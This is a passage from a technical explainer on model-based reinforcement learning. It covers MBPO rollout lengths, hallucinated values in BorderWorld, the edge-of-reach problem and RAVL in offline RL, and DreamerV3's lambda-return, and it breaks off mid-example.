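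Janner and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained models on different amounts of data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and measured each model's error on the newer policies without retraining it. The error rose as the policy moved away, but more slowly for models trained on more data. If ε_m′ is the model's error on the new policy's own states, the third term becomes kε_m′/(1 − γ) and the constant 2 drops out of the second. An extra step then changes the bracket by (ε_m′ − γ^k·ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is negative when ε_m′ is smaller than γ^k·ε_π.

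Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1. The rollout length that gives the best bound is 69 steps if ε_m′ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. The revised bound can therefore justify using a model, but the best length is very sensitive to ε_m′, which is hard to measure. The bound is also still far too loose to guarantee anything. In the 11-step case, C falls only from 2,000 to about 1,989 times r_max. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't lead directly to an algorithm, and they chose the rollout lengths by experiment.

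### How long the rollouts should be in practice

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as the model improved. Using one-step rollouts throughout preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well than training on shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues let rollouts grow to 25 steps for the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, and kept them at one step for the remaining tasks.

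With these settings, MBPO did as well on Ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after three million. The extra updates alone don't account for this, because SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when Janner and colleagues gave it a similar number of updates per real step but no model.

Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy was exploiting errors in the model. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. But the Hopper model was far from perfect. When they replayed one 450-step sequence of actions in it a thousand times, the regular hopping motion gradually broke down. The policy had little chance to exploit such errors because its training rollouts were much shorter.

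### The same agent on another benchmark

All these results come from tasks in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. They wrote a much faster version of MBPO that uses only one-step rollouts, and kept all settings the same across both collections. Both collections use the MuJoCo physics engine and contain similar robots.

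On Gym, the reimplemented MBPO learned as efficiently as the original and consistently outperformed SAC. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, it never improved on a randomly initialised policy, although SAC learned all six. A later paper by the same researchers reports seven such failures. A second Dyna-style agent, ALM, which uses a different actor-critic algorithm, showed the same pattern. MBPO without its imagined data is just SAC, so that data must have caused the failures. Compounding error can't have been the reason, because every rollout lasted one step.

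Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested several other explanations:

- **Model error.** On Gym, the model's error settled well below 25 per cent of the size of what it was predicting. On the failed tasks it stayed above 25 per cent, and on the two hopper tasks above 100. The more imagined data they used, the worse the results were, and on one humanoid task even a little did severe damage.
- **A perfect model.** When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, MBPO began to learn on tasks where it had failed completely. On four of the six tasks in this test, though, it still did not consistently learn as efficiently as SAC.
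- **The critic.** On the failed tasks its values were mostly far too low or close to zero, though on the four-legged robots they were too high. Layer normalisation in the critic reduced the extremes but did not make MBPO reliably better than SAC.
- **Loss of the ability to learn.** Networks that train for a long time can become less able to adapt. Resetting the actor and critic periodically rescued MBPO on the two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still on most tasks.
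- **Poor settings.** None of 441 tuning runs on two of the tasks produced consistent performance.

They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it. They did not extend this conclusion to every agent that learns from imagined data, because DreamerV3 does very well on the Control Suite.

A year later they found a way to close most of it. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traces the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The same network predicts the change in state and the reward, and MBPO doesn't put the two on a common scale. On the humanoid task they examined, errors in predicting the state dominated training, and the network predicted rewards close to zero regardless of the real rewards. About 95 per cent of the critic's training data was imagined, so the critic learned low values throughout.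 In the earlier experiments its values had sometimes fallen to around −100 million, although every reward in the Control Suite lies between 0 and 1.

The second detail is that MBPO predicts the change from one state to the next instead of the next state itself. This is common practice and works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the model's predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled each target separately and had the network predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they lifted MBPO above SAC on five of the seven tasks it had failed, without hurting its results on Gym.

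The model's errors misled the critic by making it too pessimistic. A single step was enough, so short rollouts can't prevent this. Measures of uncertainty don't seem to prevent it either. Two later variants of MBPO that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on the humanoid task until they got the same repair. One likely reason is that the networks in the ensemble all had the same fault, so their predictions could agree on a reward of zero and still be wrong.

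The repaired agent still fails on the two hopper tasks. Removing a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, let it match SAC at standing but not at hopping. The repair also does not explain the result of the earlier test with the simulator, because a perfect model has no badly scaled rewards to fix.

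## BorderWorld: learning from the values of states that do not exist

A one-step rollout can mislead the critic if the model predicts a next state that doesn't exist, even when every predicted reward is correct. The critic still assigns that state a value, and bootstrapping uses it to update the value of a real state. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) calls such states hallucinated. Its hallucinated value hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states makes it harder for an agent to learn a good policy. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) is the revised version of the paper.

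### One step into the border

BorderWorld is a grid with a goal in the centre and an outer border of squares that the agent can never enter. The agent moves north, east, south or west, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It learns by Q-learning, so it has a critic but no separate actor, and it normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A step west changes the agent's position in the same way almost everywhere on the grid. On the squares beside the western border, the agent stays put, but a neural network trained on steps from the rest of the grid will probably generalise from them and predict that the agent moves into the border.

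Suppose the agent is on a square s beside this border, 20 steps from the goal, and has already learned the correct values of all real squares. With γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal is worth 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. A step west only wastes time, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122. The border square still has its starting value of 1. (The discount factor and starting value are those that Jafferjee (2020), in *Chasing Hallucinated Value*, used in the master's thesis behind the paper.) When the model predicts a step from s into the border, the target for going west is

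0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

With a learning rate of 0.1, Q(s, west) rises to 0.122 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.122) = 0.20. This is already more than 0.135, so the agent walks into the wall the next time it is at s.

Walking into the wall barely corrects the mistake. The agent stays at s with no reward, and the target for this real step bootstraps from the best value at s, now inflated to 0.20. This makes the target 0.18, so Q(s, west) falls by only 0.002. If the agent makes one imagined update like the first for every real one, Q(s, west) settles at about 0.82. The error comes from the border square, which keeps its value of 1 because the agent can never reach it and so has no real experience to correct that value.

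Ordinary updates then spread the inflated value inwards. Eventually, on the straight line from s to the goal, the agent would turn back towards the wall whenever it was more than 11 steps from the goal.

The model gets a single step wrong, by one square, so compounding error plays no part. It also predicts no false reward, unlike the video models that showed missed grasps succeeding. An agent that worked out the consequences of the faulty model exactly would still head for the goal, because the model contains no reward in the border. The harm comes from stopping after one step and using a value that the critic never learned in place of the rewards that would follow. Jafferjee and colleagues add that real states that the agent rarely visits can cause the same problem, since their values are also close to arbitrary.

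### Which states learn from which

Whether a Dyna agent makes this kind of update depends on how it uses its model. Jafferjee and colleagues compared four variants that differ in two choices. The model can run forward, predicting what follows a state and an action, or backward, predicting which state came before. The update can bootstrap after one step or after adding up the rewards of several steps.

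All four variants keep real transitions in a queue, ordered by the gap between target and current value, largest first. After each real step, the agent takes the first transition from the queue and extends it by one imagined step for each possible action. It then updates the critic and returns the longer sequences to the queue, where it may extend them again. The setting β controls how much each imagined step lowers a sequence's priority. At β = 0 the agent never extends a sequence a second time, and at β = 1 length does not affect priority.

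| Variant | State whose value changes | State it bootstraps from |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The state before the newest one (real at first, then imagined) | The newest imagined state |
| Forward, multi-step | The real state where the sequence starts | The newest imagined state |
| Backward, one-step | The newest imagined state | The state right after it (real at first, then imagined) |
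| Backward, multi-step | The newest imagined state | The real state where the sequence ends |

Both forward variants make the harmful update as soon as the model steps from s into the border. The one-step version can slowly repair the damage because it then updates the border squares too. But with a learning rate of 0.1, an update that moves a border value from 1 towards 0.9 × 1 lowers it only to 0.99. Each border square would need about 190 such updates before it stopped attracting the agent. The multi-step version never corrects the border because it changes only the value of the real starting state.

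With a backward model, the first imagined step is harmless. The model may predict that the agent came to s from the border, but this changes only the border's value, and the agent never acts there. The second step can be harmful in the one-step version, because if the model predicts that the agent had entered the border from s, the update moves the value of s towards the border's value. Setting β to 0 prevents this, but the agent then loses the benefit of longer rollouts.

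The multi-step backward variant can take the second step safely because its update adds up the predicted rewards and bootstraps from the real state at the end, however far back the sequence goes. For the detour from s into the border and back, the target is 0.9² × 0.135 = 0.11 instead of 0.9, so the agent has no reason to go west. This works only because the update lengthens with the sequence. If every update covered exactly three steps, a state five steps back would bootstrap from an imagined state.

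Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had already argued that a poor backward model does less harm because it mostly changes the values of fictional states. The argument is clearest when values are stored in a table, since in a neural network these updates can also change the values of real states. Jafferjee and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They reason that a large enough network can fit an imagined state separately if it is far from all real states, and that if it is close to them, a target based on a real state's value should roughly agree with what the critic has already learned. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, and in his thesis Jafferjee calls the lack of visible interference in the experiments surprising.

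### Results in BorderWorld

Jafferjee and colleagues built the fault into the BorderWorld model by hand. The model was exact except that it allowed steps into and along the border. They started all values at 1 to make the border look attractive. In the revised version, they ran each variant for 250,000 steps on a 42-by-42 grid and averaged the results of 30 runs. Each agent made about five updates per real step, one from real and four from imagined experience.

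Both forward variants collected some reward early on and then almost none, as did the one-step backward variant when it could extend its sequences. After 100,000 steps, their critics gave high values to real squares near the border, although the only reward is in the centre. The multi-step backward variant and the one-step backward variant with β = 0, which bootstrap only from real states, learned the task. Their critics' values near the border stayed low, and the multi-step variant performed better.

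Jafferjee's thesis reports that the one-step forward variant failed at every setting of β, including 0. With β = 0, each rollout is one imagined step from a real state, so even the shortest possible rollouts failed. The one-step backward variant, with β = 0.9, briefly did better than Q-learning without a model, but it stopped improving after about 25,000 steps as the values near the border gradually rose.

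The experiment shows that hallucinated values can stop an agent from learning, but its design made them as misleading as possible. If the border values had started at 0, the target for stepping west from s would have been 0, and the same faulty model would have done no harm.

### Three classic benchmarks

Jafferjee and colleagues then tested the variants on three standard tasks with models learned from data. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Catcher it catches falling fruit with a paddle, and in Puddleworld it crosses a square while avoiding puddles that carry a penalty. The models were neural networks trained on 100,000 transitions collected by a trained agent that acted randomly about half the time. The critic was a linear function of 200 features taken from another trained network. Its starting weights were random, so its initial values were too high for some states and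 too low for others.

The multi-step backward variant did best on all three tasks. On Catcher and Puddleworld, both forward variants and the one-step backward variant with longer sequences did worse than plain Q-learning. Each of them was Q-learning with imagined updates added, so those updates must have done harm. The one-step backward variant with β = 0 did well on Cartpole and Catcher but did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because it spreads information about rewards too slowly.

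In Jafferjee's thesis, the multi-step backward variant came close to its best performance on Puddleworld after about 2,000 real steps, half as many as the next best method needed. It also tolerated long rollouts, performing only 6 per cent worse on Cartpole at β = 1 than at β = 0.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence for it than the BorderWorld experiment. They compare learning algorithms and don't show how many of the predicted states were impossible. The multi-step backward variant also has other advantages. It passes rewards back quickly, and it relies less on the critic's estimates because it adds up more predicted rewards before bootstrapping.

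The Cartpole result is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis as worded. The one-step forward variant beat Q-learning there, although it updates the values of real states towards those of imagined ones. MBPO makes the same kind of update and learned efficiently on the Gym tasks. The narrower claim that such updates do harm when the critic's value for the imagined state is badly wrong fits both results better.

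Jafferjee and colleagues also tested retraining the models every 32 real steps while the agent learned. This could help because an agent that keeps walking into a wall collects the data needed to correct the model's mistake. Retraining generally helped the forward variants more than the backward ones, and made some of the backward ones much worse. The multi-step backward variant still did best on Catcher and Puddleworld. On Cartpole the differences shrank, and the one-step forward variant did well with β = 0 but very poorly at other settings.

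This kind of correction also works only when the imagined value is too high. If it is too low, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the model.

### What a backward model should predict

A forward model only has to learn how the environment responds to an action, but the correct prediction for a backward model also depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. Suppose the agent has just tried to move west and is now at s, which has a wall to its west. It may have come from the next square to the east, or it may have already been at s and walked into the wall. The likelihood of each depends on how often the agent's policy visits each square. A network trained to minimise squared error, as the benchmark models were, would predict the average of the two positions, which lies between squares and is not a real state.

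Jafferjee and colleagues acknowledge that a state can have several predecessors. They collected the training data with one fixed policy for each task and leave open whether data from a different policy would have produced a more useful backward model.

Van Hasselt and colleagues saw what may be a sign of this problem in a grid of four rooms. An agent learned faster from one-step updates with a backward model than with a forward model, both when moves were predictable and when a fifth of them went to a random neighbouring square. With predictable moves, however, the forward-model agent eventually matched one that replayed its recorded experience, while the backward-model agent ended up slightly worse. The researchers suspect the influence of the agent's early behaviour on the backward model faded slowly. The early episodes were the longest, so they supplied most of the data.

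The evidence for the multi-step backward variant also comes only from small tasks. The state in each of the four tasks consists of at most four numbers, and the agents had no actor network. A backward model of camera images would have to choose among far more possible pasts.

### Rejecting impossible states

An agent can also keep its forward model and skip the updates that lead to impossible states. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) trains an extra network, the evaluator, to estimate how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The evaluator learns by a rule like the critic's, in which the distance from a state to a target is 1 plus the estimated distance from the next state. If the agent never reaches the target, the estimate keeps growing. The training targets include states the model has imagined, so the evaluator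 can learn that they are unreachable.

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to a one-step forward Dyna agent. The agent cancels an update if the evaluator estimates less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the imagined state in one step. On two families of grid worlds with deadly lava squares, adding the evaluator brought the Q-values closer to the correct ones and improved performance. The agent still updated real states towards imagined ones whenever the estimate was at least 5 per cent, which supports the narrower version of the hypothesis.

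The evaluator can also catch a second kind of error, in which the predicted state exists but can't be reached from the current one. In one of the grid worlds, the agent picks up a sword that it can't put down, so a predicted next state without the sword is impossible, even though the agent may have been in that state earlier. But the evaluator also learns from its own estimates, so it can make mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

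*A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Roice, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) avoids predicting individual next states. Its agent plans over a set of subgoals, using models that cover only the area around each one. The agent passes value between the subgoals, and using the result sped up ordinary learning in several environments.

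## Failure with a perfect model: the edge-of-reach experiments

In BorderWorld, untrained values did harm because the model predicted squares that the agent could never enter, which a perfect model would not have done. But an agent can also bootstrap from untrained values of states that do exist, if its rollouts always stop on reaching them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that agents did much worse on seven of nine datasets when given a perfect model.

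### Learning without new data

These agents use offline reinforcement learning. They learn from a fixed dataset and never act in the real environment during training, which is useful in areas like medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. But a dataset contains the results of only some actions. Suppose the corridor robot's recordings never include a step left from the middle square. The critic never trains on the value of that action, but if its estimate happens to be high, the actor will choose the action and the targets for other squares will bootstrap from that estimate. A robot that could still act in the real environment would soon step left and observe the actual result.

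With a world model, the agent can try the missing action in imagination. Most methods of this kind run MBPO on the dataset, training SAC on short rollouts from recorded states. This often fails without further safeguards. The methods' designers blamed the model's errors, which an offline agent can't correct with new data, so they penalised the agent for going where the model is uncertain:

- **MOPO**, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOPO*, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. The penalty is λ times the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts.
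- **MOReL**, from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, compares the networks' predictions of the next state. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the rollout ends in an artificial state called HALT, with a large negative reward.
- **MOBILE**, a 2023 method, bases its penalty on how much the critic's target varies with the network that predicts the next state.

Yu and colleagues support their penalty with a proof. Let u(s, a) be an upper bound on the model's error, and let λ convert this error into a loss of value. The agent trains on the reward

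r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

With this reward, no policy's return in the model exceeds its real return. The policy π̂ that scores highest in the penalised model also satisfies, for every other policy π,

real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u that π collects in the model. One λε(π) is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model undervaluing π. If the model is perfect, u is zero everywhere and π̂ is optimal.

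The proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the penalised model. But in its main benchmark, MOPO trained SAC on rollouts of one or five steps, so no rollout covered a full episode.

### Replacing the model with the simulator

Sims and colleagues tested a perfect model by keeping the short rollouts from recorded states but having the MuJoCo simulator supply the next states and rewards. The simulator has no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero and the methods reduce to the same procedure. One set of runs therefore represents all of them.

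The datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from all the experience collected while training an agent to a set level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium data with recordings of a fully trained policy. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | MOBILE with a learned model | Same procedure with the true dynamics |
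|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 |

Sims and colleagues say that existing methods "completely fail" when the model has no errors. That fairly describes the results on five of the nine datasets, but scores barely changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets.

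The swap both makes the model accurate and removes the penalty. Losing the penalty seems to have caused the failure. Yu and colleagues had already run MBPO with a learned model and no penalty on an earlier version of these datasets, and it scored 4.9 on Hopper medium and 7.6 on Walker medium-expert. With a perfect model, the scores were still only 17.2 and 7.7. If model error had been the main problem, the perfect model should have solved it.

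The result doesn't apply to every offline method. Kidambi and colleagues' implementation of MOReL updates its policy using rollouts of 400 or 500 steps, the full length of their shortened tasks. Training it with a perfect model would be close to ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the MOReL paper's claim that the method doesn't need severely truncated rollouts.

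### States that only the last step can reach

Sims and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on where rollouts stop. Suppose the corridor is longer, with the charger at square 0 and no other reward. The dataset covers squares 1 to 4, and each rollout lasts three steps. If the robot starts on square 4 and keeps walking away from the charger, the agent stores three transitions: 4 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 to 7. The critic updates the square where each transition begins, so it trains on squares 4, 5 and 6. Square 7 supplies the target for square 6, but the critic never trains on square 7 because no transition begins there.

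The critic can still train on a square where some rollouts end if other rollouts reach it earlier. A rollout from square 3 can end on square 6, but one from square 4 reaches it in two steps and continues. No policy can reach square 7 in fewer than three steps from anywhere in the dataset, so any rollout that reaches it ends there and the critic never trains on it.

Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. Let ρ_t,π(s) be the probability that a rollout from the dataset is in state s after t steps under policy π. In a deterministic environment with rollouts of k steps, s is edge-of-reach if

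- ρ_k,π(s) > 0 for at least one policy π, and
- ρ_t,π(s) = 0 for every policy π and every t from 1 to k − 1.

A state in the dataset gets updates as a starting point, so it should not count as edge-of-reach, although the formal definition leaves out t = 0. When the environment is random, almost any state may have a tiny chance of coming up early, so the definition requires that chance to be below a small threshold rather than exactly zero.

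Now suppose that the critic's initial value for square 7 is 2, although no return in this corridor can exceed 1. With γ = 0.9, repeated updates produce these values:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Learned value | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

Even a robot right beside the charger would turn round and walk away from it, although the model had predicted every state and reward correctly. More imagined data wouldn't help, because the robot can visit square 7 in a million rollouts without trying an action there.

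Sims and colleagues prove that an error of size ε at the last step contributes γ^(k−t)ε to the value of the state after t steps. The error therefore shrinks as it moves back towards the start, and if the critic were a table, the errors would grow no larger than those in the values above. With a neural network, values can grow without limit because square 7 has no separate entry. Raising the value of square 6 can also raise that of square 7, which raises the next target for square 6. Meanwhile, the actor keeps choosing whichever action the critic overrates most.

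### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

When Sims and colleagues trained an agent on Walker medium-expert with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's Q-values exploded to more than 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. On one HalfCheetah and one Hopper dataset, the predicted rewards were slightly below the true ones.

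False rewards therefore can't explain the explosion, although they explained the VizDoom controller's high scores. Impossible states like those in BorderWorld could cause it, but they aren't necessary, because the agents also failed with the true dynamics, which never produce an impossible state.

To test the mechanism directly, Sims and colleagues built a small environment where the agent moves around a plane and each action is a displacement added to its position. Rollouts began at random points in a central square and lasted 10 steps, although a full episode lasts 30. The agent used the true dynamics throughout.

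The agent improved for the first 25 epochs of training. Then its policy began to move toward positions that it had not tried and whose values the critic overestimated. Until about epoch 160, these positions were within reach, so visiting them could still correct their values. After that, the agent arrived at edge-of-reach states, whose values could not be corrected. Its Q-values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

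Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4 per cent of states over the course of training, and the agent learned the task, which is strong evidence that these states caused the failure in this environment. The same correction can't be used outside such a test because the correct values are unknown.

### RAVL: taking the lowest of many estimates

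Longer rollouts are one possible remedy, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* pursues. Sims and colleagues kept the rollouts short and changed the critic. Their method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains N critics and gives all of them the target

r + γ · min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′))

The critics start from different random weights and learn roughly the same values for the states they train on. They don't train on edge-of-reach states, so their estimates there stay spread out, and the lowest is probably well below the average.

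Suppose the critics' estimates for square 7 average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. SAC already uses two critics and takes the lower value, which would average about 1.44. The target for walking from square 6 to square 7 would be 1.29, still far more than the 0.59 for turning back. With ten critics, the lowest estimate averages about 0.46 and the target falls to 0.42, so the robot turns back. This works only if the critics' estimates differ enough, so RAVL adds a training term that keeps the critics diverse. In the two-dimensional environment, the estimates' spread was much larger at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent with the correct values filled in.

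RAVL takes both the minimum and the diversity term from EDAC, an offline method without a world model, but the minimum has a different effect in each method. EDAC's critics train on the actions in the dataset, so their estimates differ whenever the actor chooses other actions, and the minimum keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. RAVL's critics also train on the actor's choices in imagined rollouts, so their estimates differ mainly for states beyond the rollouts' reach, and the agent is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. This may be why RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah medium and EDAC 65.9.

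RAVL averaged 96.0 with the true dynamics and 93.8 with a learned model on the nine datasets in the table above. Its lowest score with the true dynamics was 76.4. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the diversity term for these runs, while the penalty methods had nothing left to tune.

With a learned model, RAVL scored slightly below MOBILE, averaging 77.3 against 80.0 across 12 D4RL datasets, including three recorded from random policies. RAVL came this close without any penalty for model uncertainty, which suggests that errors in these models do little harm in rollouts of one to five steps.

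Sims and colleagues also added RAVL to an offline version of DreamerV2 with five-step rollouts and tested it on eight datasets where the agent sees only camera images. The average score rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain relative to the variation between runs. The largest improvement was on a medium dataset for Walker, from 34.1 to 48.6, while both mixed datasets got worse. They argue that this pattern fits their account, because medium data cover fewer states and so should leave more of them at the edge of reach. But they kept DreamerV2's penalty for model uncertainty because removing it lowered performance. The results therefore support combining RAVL with that penalty more than they support blaming edge-of-reach states alone.

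### Did the penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues argue that model error wasn't the main problem, and that penalties for model uncertainty helped so much by accident. Models are usually less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Lowering the reward for going to these states can therefore offset their inflated value.

MOPO's penalty was positively correlated with the spread of RAVL's critics on all three datasets tested, with coefficients of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. Even the highest correlation explains only about a quarter of the variation, so the penalty is a poor detector of edge-of-reach states. It may still work if a rough deterrent is enough to keep the actor away from them.

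Yu and colleagues have evidence for the original explanation. They used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to train an agent to jump, which requires it to reach states outside the data. MOPO's average return was 4,017 with its penalty and −981 without it. When they used the model's true prediction error as the penalty instead of an estimate, the return was 3,819. This is what one would expect if model error were the problem. But the true error also tends to grow away from the data, so penalizing it would discourage visits to edge-of-reach states too.

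MOReL gives clearer evidence that model errors matter. Kidambi and colleagues trained the same policy-gradient algorithm in a learned model without the HALT state. The policy did well at first, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker its performance in the real environment could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. The rollouts ran to the end of the task, so few states could have been just out of reach, and the policy more likely failed because it exploited the model's errors. HALT can protect against both problems. It stops the policy from collecting rewards where the model is unreliable, and it gives the end of the rollout a fixed low value instead of an untrained one.

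A more direct test of the accident theory would use the simulator for the rollouts but keep the penalty from the learned ensemble. If the scores recovered, the penalty must help for some reason other than compensating for model errors. Sims and colleagues did not run this comparison. They accept that model error is a separate problem that could matter more in other environments, and say RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty.

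The older account remains common. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, attributes the poor performance of unprotected offline agents to inevitable model errors.

### Agents that keep collecting data

DreamerV3 shares some of the conditions that cause the problem. Its rollouts start from recorded states and stop after 15 steps. In a code example for Dreamer-style agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value of a rollout's last state enters the targets for earlier states, but the last state gets no target of its own. If a state can be reached only on the fifteenth step, imagined rollouts never train the critic on it.

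DreamerV3, by contrast, keeps acting in the real environment. In the long corridor, a robot that overrates square 7 would walk there and find nothing. Square 7 would enter the replay buffer, later rollouts would start from it, and its value would fall. With three-step rollouts, the edge would then move out to square 10. An inflated value at the edge can make the agent explore, though this wastes some real steps. As in BorderWorld, real experience can't correct the values of states that exist only in the model, and it seldom corrects values that are too low.

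Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran the closest online counterpart to the true-dynamics experiment when they gave MBPO a perfect model. MBPO's one-step rollouts should have made edge-of-reach states common, since any state they reached outside the replay buffer would be one. Yet MBPO did better with the perfect model than with the learned one, whereas the offline agents collapsed when given the true dynamics. A plausible reason is that MBPO keeps collecting new data, although the two experiments also used different tasks. Edge-of-reach states may explain part of the remaining gap between MBPO and SAC, but the experiment didn't test this.

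Other evidence also suggests that new data limit the critic's errors. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared agents that learn in imagination with and without collecting their own data. Those that could not collect data had much larger errors in their value estimates, which the paper attributes to the lack of self-correction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edge-of-reach states, because new data correct the world model as well as the critic.

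Correcting value estimates can take a long time. *Dream-MPC* measured the value estimates of TD-MPC2, an online agent that plans with a learned model, as it learned to make a simulated dog run. The estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. The paper concludes that the causes may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

Sims and colleagues ran no online experiments. They suggest studying whether edge-of-reach states bias the way online agents explore.

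## DreamerV3's lambda-return: how much of the critic's target is its own prediction

Like the offline agents, DreamerV3 uses the critic to estimate the value of a rollout's last state. It also uses the critic's values for the intermediate states, and combines all of these values with the predicted rewards into a single target, the lambda-return. In a task that gives the same reward at every step, about 97 per cent of that target comes from the critic's own predictions.

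### Averaging short and long targets

Suppose an imagined rollout passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_H, where H is the horizon. Let r₀ be the predicted reward for the step from s₀ to s₁, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. (Earlier formulas called the first reward r₁.) The agent can add up rewards for any number of steps n and let the critic estimate the rest:

Gₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

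The lambda-return is a weighted average of these targets:

R₀ = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + … + λ^(H−2)·G_(H−1)) + λ^(H−1)·G_H

Each target gets λ times the weight of the one before it, except the longest, which gets all the remaining weight. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula in this form for the first Dreamer agent.

Programs usually calculate the same quantity backwards from the end of the rollout. They start with R_H = V(s_H) and apply

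Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

for each earlier state. Substituting the formula for R₁ into the one for R₀, then R₂ and so on, shows how much each prediction counts. As long as the episode continues, the reward rₖ has weight (γλ)ᵏ. Each value V(sₙ) before the last has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹γⁿ, and the last value has weight λ^(H−1)·γ^H.

The continuation flag cₜ is 1 if the episode goes on after the step and 0 if it ends. When the robot reaches its charger, c is 0 and the target is just the reward, with no contribution from the critic. In an imagined rollout, the world model has to predict c, and it can get this wrong too. Suppose a task never ends but the model gives each step a 99 per cent chance of continuing, and the agent uses that probability as c. With γ = 0.997, the effective discount factor falls to 0.987, so the agent looks about 77 steps ahead instead of 333. Even if it predicted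 every reward correctly, it would value a constant reward at less than a quarter of the correct amount.

Papers index the formula differently. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) uses the version above for IRIS, with a termination flag d = 1 − c in place of c. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) numbers the reward and the flag by the state in which a step ends, so it writes rₜ₊₁. The DreamerV3 paper (Hafner and colleagues) writes V(sₜ) where the version above has V(sₜ₊₁). Read literally, this would put a state's old value into its own target. The difference is probably only in the indexing, because DreamerV3 predicts the reward, the flag and the value from the same imagined state. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) keeps DreamerV3's actor and critic unchanged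 but writes V(sₜ₊₁).

### A three-step example

Take the long corridor again, with the charger at square 0, no other reward and γ = 0.9. The robot starts on square 5 and imagines walking three steps towards the charger, which takes it to square 2. It collects no reward on the way. The correct values of squares 4, 3 and 2 are 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. If the critic has learned them and λ is 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

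- R₃ = V(square 2) = 0.9
- R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.81
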